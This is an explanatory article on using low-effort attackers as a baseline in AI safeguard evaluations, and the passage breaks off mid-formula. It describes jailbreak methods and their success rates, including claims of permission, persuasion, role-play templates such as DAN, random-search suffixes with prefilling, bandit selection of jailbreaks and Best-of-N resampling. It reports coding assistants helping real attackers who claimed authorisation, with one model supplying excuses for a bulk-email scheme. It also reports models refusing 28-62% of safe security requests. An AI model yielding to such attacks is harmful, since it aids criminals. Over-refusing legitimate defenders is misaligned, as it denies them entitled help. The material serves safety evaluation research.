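# Low-effort attackers as a required baseline in AI safety evaluations

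## What a low-effort baseline is and what it can show

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep those models from helping people do serious harm, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. A safeguard is any measure with this purpose, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Developers and outside researchers test a safeguard by attacking it and counting how often they succeed, which depends heavily on how hard they try. A low-effort baseline is the result obtained by an attacker who deliberately uses little effort, reported beside the results of stronger attacks. A minimal-effort adversary is the written specification of that attacker, who uses the least effort needed to apply known methods competently.

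### How a safeguard test works

Developers can put safeguards in several places. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes capability limitation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), such as filtering the training data so the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline. Filters around the model block requests or finished answers that look dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses "system safeguards" for barriers inside a running product, "access safeguards" for measures that keep bad actors off the product, and "maintenance safeguards" for measures that keep the others effective over time. Jailbreak tests mostly probe system safeguards.

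A test starts with a set of harmful requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used 360 of them in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. The requests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half are technical questions, and two outside experts rated each one for whether it had any ordinary legitimate use. Poorly chosen requests make the results unreliable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. One asked for tips on adult dating apps, and answering it would not be a safety failure.

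The attack turns each request into the prompt the model receives. It might wrap the request in a story, translate it, or run a computer search for hours to find a wording that works. It might also send the request unchanged.

Then a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to look for, or another language model with a marking scheme, and the choice can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model marked the answers for how specific and convincing they were. Of 50 answers the researchers checked from one of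 the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge finds a success within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate measures the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. If one of ten attempts at a request works, the request counts as a success and the nine failures do not affect the rate.

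Every ASR is also specific to a particular attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends describing that attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model. For example, the threat model for a phone's PIN might be a stranger who picks the phone up on a bus and wants the photos, rather than a police laboratory. The attack budget is the number of attempts or the amount of computation, money or time the attacker may use. If the phone locks permanently after ten wrong guesses, the stranger has a budget of ten guesses. In a static attack, the stranger tries the ten most common PINs, as they would on any other phone. In an adaptive attack, the stranger notices smudges over four of the digits on the screen and tries only PINs that use those digits.

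Timm and colleagues class an attack on a language model as static even if a second model rewrites the request once, as long as that model never sees how the target responds. They use "dynamic" only for methods that query the target repeatedly and adapt to the results. By the same logic, sending the same prompt fifty times is static, because the prompt doesn't change in response to the answers.

An attacker's budget can be a range instead of a single number. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), red team members, who play the attacker, work through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots each member's time against the number of requests fulfilled. A low-effort baseline corresponds to the left-hand end of such a curve, where the attacker has spent little time.

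### Why a cheap success proves more than a cheap failure

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working method is enough to show that a defence can fail, while the defender has to show that no method works. This supports including a low-effort baseline, because a simple attack takes little work to run and is enough to show a weakness if it succeeds.

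The minimum attack cost, c*, is the least that any attacker must spend to reach a given success rate against a given system. An attack that reaches that rate for $50 proves that c* is at most $50. This is true even if it isn't the best possible attack, and a better attack found later can only reduce that upper limit. A $50 attack that fails doesn't set a lower limit on c*, because it rules out only one method at one price. The true c* might be a thousand times higher, or another cheap method that nobody tried might work for $20.

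The FAR.AI study has examples of both outcomes. Timm and colleagues collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and ran these against the flagship models of four companies in the summer of 2026. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a risk domain (their threshold was 75%). Finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

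The $14,000 is a lower limit only on the cost of continuing the same random search, not on c*. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the UK institute's red team developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours. In April 2026 the same team had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, yet FAR.AI's random search found nothing when run on GPT-5.5 about two months later. OpenAI may have fixed something in between, and a government red team is not a low-effort attacker. Still, the failure of random combinations was poor evidence about what specialists could do in an afternoon. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets their proposed minimum standard for safeguards may still be insecure, but one that falls short certainly lacks state-of-the-art security.

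The upper limit holds only if the successes are real and the price includes every expense. The FAR.AI figures meet the first condition fairly well. When checked against 600 hand-labelled answers, the automated judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the genuine jailbreaks, so its errors probably make the models look more expensive to break than they are. The price is less reliable. The $58 figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and someone starting from nothing would have to build them. Account bans also add to the cost. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* adjusts the red team's curves for banning, and a person who sends the same question about a pathogen fifty times may well lose several accounts.

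Earlier research on image classifiers used low-effort attacks to check stronger ones. In that research, an attacker makes a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues argued that if random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has got stuck, and the defence may only have hidden the gradient. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. With repaired attacks, they broke six completely and one partially. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, described how the attack used for testing becomes a stand-in for the real risk, so that models can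 end up optimised against the stand-in. A year later, the checklist from Carlini and colleagues included trying at least 10,000 random alterations per image and confirming that they succeed less often than the strong attack.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a new defence for its chatbot on 100 harmful requests (the figures here are invented). For each request, a search program spends an hour of computing time refining a disguised version, then sends the final version once. A careful judge finds harmful help in two of the 100 answers, so the company reports an ASR of 2%. An outsider then sends each original request 50 times, exactly as written, and uses the same judge. For 40 of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers gives harmful help, so the ASR is 40%.

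Both numbers are correct. The 2% shows only that this search program, with one answer per request, gets help with two requests in a hundred. An attack that takes more effort is not necessarily stronger, so a low score can mean that the defence is good or that the attack suited it badly, and the 2% alone is not enough to tell which. Most readers will still conclude that a determined attacker fails 98 times out of 100, because an hour of computing sounds like determination.

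The 40% figure means that someone with no technical skill, who can send 50 messages and recognise a useful answer, can get help with 40 of these requests. If a message costs one cent, an attacker needs to spend at most 50 cents on each of those 40. The share of answers that were harmful could be much lower than 40%, because small chances add up quickly over repeated attempts. The outsider collected 5,000 answers, and as few as 40 of them, or 0.8%, could have been harmful.

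The 40% result also does not show that plain repetition is the better attack, because the search program got one answer per request and the outsider got fifty. Sending each disguised request fifty times might raise its success rate to 70% or leave it at 2%. The outsider's result does establish that 2% was not the upper limit on attackers' success. If the outsider had got 1% instead, the company's claim would be better supported, but only for attackers who repeat their requests.

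Nguyen and colleagues found something very similar with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests, took one answer to each, and recorded no successes. AutoDAN, an elaborate attack that generates disguised prompts through 100 rounds of genetic search, also scored zero with its one final answer per request. Then they asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request, at an ordinary randomness setting, and a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 is old and small, so these percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the reporting problem does not depend on the model. The researchers recommend testing unmodified requests twice, once with a single attempt and once with as many responses as the attack gets.

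That recommendation goes beyond what "baseline" usually means in this field. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, compares a system's behaviour under attack with its behaviour without an attack, to measure how much the attack degrades it. A low-effort baseline adds a condition between these two, in which the attacker makes little effort.

### Three claims that need different evidence

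People arguing about low-effort attacks tend to conflate three claims: that these attacks work, that they work as well as elaborate ones, and that safety evaluations should have to include them. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and doubt the other two.

A demonstration is enough to show that low-effort attacks work. It needs a named system, genuinely harmful requests, a stated budget and a validated judge, but no comparison with other attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming in this role as a kind of "existence proof". The proof covers only one system at one time. In the FAR.AI study, the same low-effort search succeeded against two companies' models and failed against those of two others, so even within a single summer, whether such attacks worked depended on the system.

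Testing whether low-effort attacks match elaborate ones requires giving both the same requests, target, judge and budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that sharing requests and judges does not equalise resources, since many evaluations leave each attack with its original search settings. Low-effort attacks can also break a model and still do much worse than skilled ones. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining techniques at random, but an experienced red-teamer who picked 500 combinations by hand from the same techniques had a much higher success rate. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the hand-picked combinations (77%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6.3%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 (46.2%) and 18 (1.8%).

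Whether evaluators should have to report a low-effort baseline depends on what current reports leave out, whether the extra number would change anyone's decision to release a model, what resources it takes to produce, and whether developers would start tuning their safeguards to pass it. A success rate, high or low, can't settle the question. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective and calls for standardised reporting of how easily attackers can bypass them. This is a good reason to want some common measure, but it leaves open whether that measure should be based on low-effort attackers.

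Carlini and colleagues considered tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility", and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to hold static or weak attacks to near-zero success rates. Someone persuaded by this could grant that low-effort attacks often work and still oppose requiring them, because an easy compulsory test may become the only test anyone runs. But low-effort attacks don't have to be as good as elaborate ones to justify the requirement, because one that succeeds puts an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, even when a better attack exists.

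## Plain requests and ready-made templates

The lowest-effort attack is to type the harmful request and send it. With slightly more effort, an attacker can add a sentence or two of ordinary persuasion, such as a claim to have permission. Using a template takes more effort still. A template is a block of text that someone else wrote and posted online, with a gap for the request. None of these methods requires programming, although picking a good template takes luck or some work.

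### The unmodified request

Whether a bare request works depends heavily on the model. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten current models 430 tasks based on known software flaws and hacking-competition puzzles. For each flaw, it asked separately for an explanation, a proof of concept that triggers the flaw, and an exploit that uses it to do damage. It counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky, and three security experts sorted the proofs of concept by how much each would help an attacker build a working weapon. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, rarely refused anything and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

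The perfect record of those five models is a little less impressive than it looks, because they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. A model that refuses anything resembling hacking will stop a low-effort attacker even if it is not good at telling attackers from defenders. The other two closed models helped with some of the risky requests.

A plain request can also be worded in more than one way. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a test of 647 harmful requests on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, with eight samples per request. In their original wording, 9.3% of the requests got at least one answer. Each request was then rewritten in three versions, from indirect to blunt, and the model answered 52.6% of the indirect versions and 1.9% of the blunt ones. Two separate graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the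 344 requests that the model refused when blunt and answered when softer, so most of the softer versions were not just milder questions that deserved an answer. A tester who writes blunt requests could therefore report that the model answers about 2% of them, while a more tactful person gets help about half the time, and neither has used a jailbreak in the usual sense.

Earlier messages in the conversation also affect whether a model helps. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests and found that they helped 75.3% of the time. Adding a made-up refusal earlier in the conversation lowered the figure to 57.8%, and adding a made-up acceptance raised it to 81.0%. The effect could be different for clearly harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who meets a refusal would do better to open a new chat, which takes almost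 no effort, than to argue.

### Claims of permission

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published a study of the prompts real attackers type into AI coding assistants. Assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the attackers had exposed these logs online through their own security mistakes (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

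Most of the time, the attackers in the logs wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others called the work a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers attack practice systems. One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model at first called his plan "phishing-adjacent". After he replied that the addresses belonged to past users of his website, the model dropped its objection and supplied an innocent explanation, which he hadn't offered, for why the files carried other companies' names.

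Some attackers put in more effort. They split a job across several sessions so that no single request looked bad, or wrote a standing permission into the files the assistant reads at the start of every session. Models sometimes refused. One model declined to run a published exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but the same operator got help with password attacks in other conversations by saying he owned the server. Another attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one.

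Getting help was often not enough to do much damage. An attacker with little grasp of programming obtained a tool for flooding targets with traffic, then spent a long time pleading with a model to fix it as its responses became less cooperative. The operator with the password attacks had the assistant try about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. People who already knew how to run an intrusion did much better. Talos rates one of them as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator. This person turned public research on a software flaw into an automated system that collected data from 54 targets. An attack success rate wouldn't measure this difference, because it counts helpful answers, not what attackers manage to do with them.

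The sample is biased, though. Talos could only read the logs of people who left them exposed, and someone that careless is probably also less likely to bother with an elaborate jailbreak. The sample excludes attackers who cleaned up after themselves, and probably also people who gave up after a refusal on the first day, since they'd have left little worth finding. Talos calls its collection a "significant corpus" but gives no refusal rate, so "most of the time" can't be converted into a percentage. The logs are still good evidence that real criminals get a lot of help with simple claims, but sophisticated jailbreaks may be more common than the logs suggest. This bias matters less for a low-effort baseline than it would elsewhere, because careless attackers are roughly the people the baseline is supposed to represent.

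Measurements on legitimate users suggest the opposite. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers also rewrote prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the models had already refused the prompts that were rewritten, and they can respond differently on a second try.

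Both findings could be right. The three models in the student study date from 2024, and each prompt was a single message with the claim already in it. According to Axios, the attackers in the Talos logs often claimed permission after a refusal, when they had nothing to lose. Someone who asks plainly first, and claims to be authorised only if that fails, avoids the penalty that Campbell and colleagues measured.

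### Ordinary persuasion

People mention other things besides permission to get their way. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from a well-known book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is one of the researchers. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, including an anabolic steroid and a barbiturate. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total (3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500).

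Another language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, where the user first asks about a related substance that the model is willing to discuss. Flattery raised compliance only from 19% to 26%.

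An earlier study by the same group found a much bigger effect on the older GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The researchers attributed the difference to the older model being smaller and unable to reason before answering, and to that study's easier request, which was to insult the user. While reasoning, the newer models sometimes identified the flattery, but persuasion still worked on average.

After a pilot, the researchers kept only substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. That's a sensible way to detect a change, but it means that 35% and 51% aren't estimates of how often these models help with dangerous chemistry in general.

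The other limitation is that many of the controls weren't plain requests. The control for authority, for example, has the model play a chemistry student whom a stranger approaches with the question, and the persuasive version replaces the stranger with Marie Curie. In the researchers' example for commitment, the control is just the question. If that holds for the whole commitment test, the bare question got help 47% of the time, more than the persuasive prompts for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) or unity (45%). Meincke and colleagues didn't set out to compare across principles, and they warn that the results depend a lot on wording. Their experiment shows that persuasion works on these models, but it's much weaker evidence that an attacker who adds persuasion to a plain question will usually gain by it.

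### Templates pasted around the request

The best-known public templates tell the model to play a character with no rules. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three of these (AIM, DAN and Developer Mode) while choosing attacks for a larger study of defences. They used 100 harmful requests and allowed five attempts at each, both with each template and as a plain request. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one success.

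| Target model | Plain request | AIM | DAN | Developer Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 33 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The templates made almost every request succeed on Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the two most advanced models in the table, requests succeeded less often with a template than without one. Luo and Han think developers have probably trained newer models to resist these fixed personas.

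The gap is only four to seven requests out of 100, and it may not involve very dangerous ones. The researchers suspect that some requests in the set no longer break the developers' current policies. A model might reasonably answer such a request when someone asks it plainly, but refuse it inside a well-known jailbreak template. In that case the template reveals the attack, but the attacker loses little of what they wanted. Both models are also no longer at the frontier. In pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, attacks in general had success rates close to zero, which is partly why the study left those models out.

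Other public templates still worked well. SequentialBreak, for example, hides the request inside a longer task, such as a bank of questions or a game. With 36 attempts per request, it succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for the plain request. So someone who copies the most famous template may do worse than someone who sends the plain request, while someone who happens to copy a less famous template does far better than either.

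Writing a template that others can copy can take real work. For *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion wrote a set of rules for the model to follow and tuned them one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finished template succeeded on all 50 test requests against that model, but on none against Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-4o. A version rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72%.

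To improve on this they used random search, which works as follows:

1. Add 25 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the prompt.
2. Change a few neighbouring tokens at random.
3. Keep the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a word like "Sure".
4. Repeat, up to 10,000 times, and start again if the search gets stuck.

For hard requests, they also started the search from an ending that had worked on an easier one. With these additions they reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, as scored by GPT-4. For most Claude models, which didn't provide the probabilities that the search needs, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer themselves, a method called prefilling.

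"Simple" in the title is relative to earlier attacks that needed the model's internal gradients or a second language model to rewrite the prompt. The attack is not simple for someone typing into a chat window, because it requires the skill to tune a template to each model, access to token probabilities, and possibly thousands of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that adapting to each model was crucial, and that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks can make models look much safer than they are.

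But anyone can now copy the results of that expert work from 2024. Two years later, Luo and Han used the published template and one ready-made ending unchanged, with 15 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 9% of requests with GPT-4o, barely above the 7% for plain requests, and on 44% with Claude Sonnet 4, where plain requests succeeded 5% of the time.

### Choosing a template without expertise

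In the FAR.AI study, an experienced red-teamer who chose techniques by hand did far better than a random search. An unskilled attacker lacks that judgement but can partly replace it with trial and error. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of jailbreak as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The machines are 70 public jailbreaks, and each pull is one harmful request sent with one of them.

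In every round, the program picks a jailbreak, applies it to the next request, and gets back a 1 if a judge finds a harmful answer or a 0 if not. The score shows only whether that jailbreak worked, not whether the other 69 would have. One of the methods tested is Thompson sampling. In its usual form, it counts the successes *s* and failures *f* of each jailbreak and estimates the success rate as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Three successes and one failure give an estimate of 4/6, or 67%, and one more failure lowers it to 4/7, or 57%. The program then draws a random value around each estimate, with a wider spread for jailbreaks it has rarely tried, and uses the jailbreak with the highest value. A failure therefore makes a jailbreak less likely to be picked again but doesn't rule it out.

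The researchers trained each method on 9,036 requests and tested it on 1,239 new ones, using 15 open-weight models as targets. With one try per request, Thompson sampling beat random selection by 37 percentage points. EXP3, which doesn't assume that each jailbreak's success rate stays the same, beat random selection by 27. The best average success rate was 97%, with five different jailbreaks per request. The models were fairly easy targets, since requests with no jailbreak succeeded 44% of the time.

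Picking jailbreaks at random may have been little better than sending the bare request. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% when the practice requests came from different subjects than the test requests, a change the researchers found made little difference. Subtracting its 37-point lead over random picking would put random picking at about 48%, close to the bare request's 44%. A jailbreak's overall strength was also an unreliable guide to how well it would work on a particular model. One of the strongest overall reached only 6% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling found others that raised the result to 49%.

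The attacker may not need a bandit algorithm. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every practice request would take more than 630,000 queries, but trying each one on about 129 requests and keeping the most successful would take no more queries than the bandit does. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this simpler method. For one Llama model, they found an order that made it choose a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate, while Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, got 67.2%. But they searched for a bad order, and an attacker who shuffles the requests would rarely get one. Testing the jailbreaks by either method probably accounts for most of the gain over picking at random.

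Either way, someone has to run a program and judge about 9,000 answers, and sending that many harmful requests to a commercial service would risk a ban. Attackers can avoid that risk by practising on a model they run themselves. EXP3 had an 87% success rate on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 after learning on the 12-billion-parameter version, only two points lower than when it learned on the target itself. Transfer to a commercial product was weaker. In a small test, EXP3 had a 21% success rate on Grok after learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and results on such products varied with the settings and the time of day.

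## Asking many times

An attacker whose request is refused can send it again. This takes no skill, and it often works because a chatbot can respond differently to the same request each time.

### Why a refused request can succeed later

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so the same request gets nearly the same answer every time.

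Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal 99 times in 100 and with "Sure" the other time. The rest of the reply usually matches its opening. A tester who asks once will probably record a refusal, but each attempt has about a 1% chance of getting help.

If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of success over *N* attempts follows in three steps:

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*.
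2. If every attempt is independent and has the same *p*, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.
3. The attacker succeeds at least once unless every attempt fails, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. The first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or 100 here. A developer who halves *p* doubles that number, which may not matter much to an attacker who automates the requests. Small values of *p* would explain why Llama 2 passed Nguyen and colleagues' single-attempt test but did badly when they repeated the requests.

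### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this and varied each attempt slightly. Their program shuffles letters within words, capitalises letters at random and swaps some characters for others, while keeping the request readable. It sends the altered request and has a language model grade the answer. If the grader finds no harmful help, the program makes fresh random changes to the original request and tries again, up to *N* attempts, so the attack remains static however long it runs.

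The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand every answer the grader flagged. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent each request to Claude once, unchanged, 0.6% succeeded. These results are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

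Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models came early. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method also worked with images of the request in varying fonts and colours, and with recordings of it that had random changes to speed, pitch and background noise.

Luck played a large part in which altered requests worked. When the researchers sent successful altered text requests again, only about 30% of the new answers were harmful. They also found no link between the changes that worked and the topic of the request. Still, 30% is far higher than the success rate of a typical first attempt, so some of the altered versions were more effective than others.

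Repetition can be added to almost any other attack. One older method, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the start of the prompt with example exchanges in which a model helps with harmful requests. On its own, it succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts with random changes alone succeeded on 74% of requests after about 6,000 attempts per request. Combining the two methods reached the same rate after 274.

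### Whether the random changes are necessary

An attacker could simply resend the original text without scrambling it. Hughes and colleagues tested this with 500 attempts per request and found that altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, got a less favourable result. They tested 17 models on 450 harmful requests, with 25 random versions of each. Some versions had characters edited, deleted or inserted throughout the request, about 5% of the total, and others had a random string of similar length inserted in one place. At temperature 0, the changes raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, which their developers had trained to refuse. Scattered changes worked better than an inserted string, sometimes twice as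 well.

But at temperature 0 an unchanged request produces only one answer, so this experiment compared 25 attempts with a single attempt. When the researchers raised the temperature so that the unchanged request also got 25 different answers, random changes mostly lowered the success rate, though deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. To avoid counting the judge's mistakes, Vega and colleagues recorded a success only if the share of compliant answers among the 25 passed a threshold, which they set separately for each type of change. A real attacker needs only one good answer. Hughes and colleagues counted a single compliant answer as a success after checking it by hand, and they also made heavier changes and allowed many more attempts. Their result is therefore the better guide to what a patient attacker would gain.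 The changes take only a few lines of code, but resending the original text takes even less effort.

### Why the curve flattens

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* holds for one request, but an attack success rate averages over many requests, some much harder than others. If half the requests in a test have *p* = 0.05 and the other half have *p* = 0.0005, the average is 0.02525. The table compares this mixture with a test in which every request has that average *p*.

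| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | All requests in the mixture | All requests if *p* were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% | 70% | 100% |

The two tests have the same success rate after one attempt but very different rates after 100. By then the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests, and further attempts help only with the hard ones, where each attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed. Putting the single-attempt rate of 2.5% into the formula predicts a 92% success rate after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 52%.

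Real requests differ in this way. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by how many attempts each one took. The rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that is hard to get past one company's model is usually hard to get past another's.

They also found that a simple formula described the flattening curve fairly well:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

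The left-hand side is zero when every request succeeds, and grows as the success rate falls. The constant *a* sets its starting level, and *b* sets how quickly it falls with extra attempts. Because this is a power law, multiplying *N* by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same factor.

The two published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, give *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The formula gives about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000, so an attacker would need 90,000 more attempts per request to raise the success rate from 78% to 88%.

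Hughes and colleagues tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests and predicting the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

A test with 10,000 attempts per request is expensive, so a tester would like to predict its result from a much smaller test. The obvious method, estimating each request's *p* from its own attempts and applying the formula to each request separately, gives wrong forecasts for hard requests. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated *p* is zero, and the formula predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed.

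*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how *p* varies across the whole set of requests. It assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives a failure rate proportional to *N*^(−α) for large *N*. A small α means that many requests have a *p* close to zero, so the failure rate falls slowly.

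Their preferred forecast starts from the failure rate measured at a small number of attempts *n* and scales it down:

failure rate at *N* = failure rate at *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, if 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%. The attack success rate would rise from 60% to 84%.

The researchers tested this on two models with three attacks and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. For example, when random character changes were used against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while the researchers predicted 89.4% and the obvious method gave 77.2%. They warn that the fitted values apply only to a particular combination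 of requests, attack and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than a more elaborate attack, ADV-LLM, which is a language model trained to write jailbreak text to add to a request. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

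### The dispute over large numbers of attempts

Researchers disagree about what happens to the curve when *N* becomes very large. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law for ordinary requests. When they added text designed to break the model's safety training, found by automated search, the failure rate on some models eventually fell much faster. They describe it with two factors:

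failure rate ≈ *CN*^(−ν) × e^(−μ*N*)

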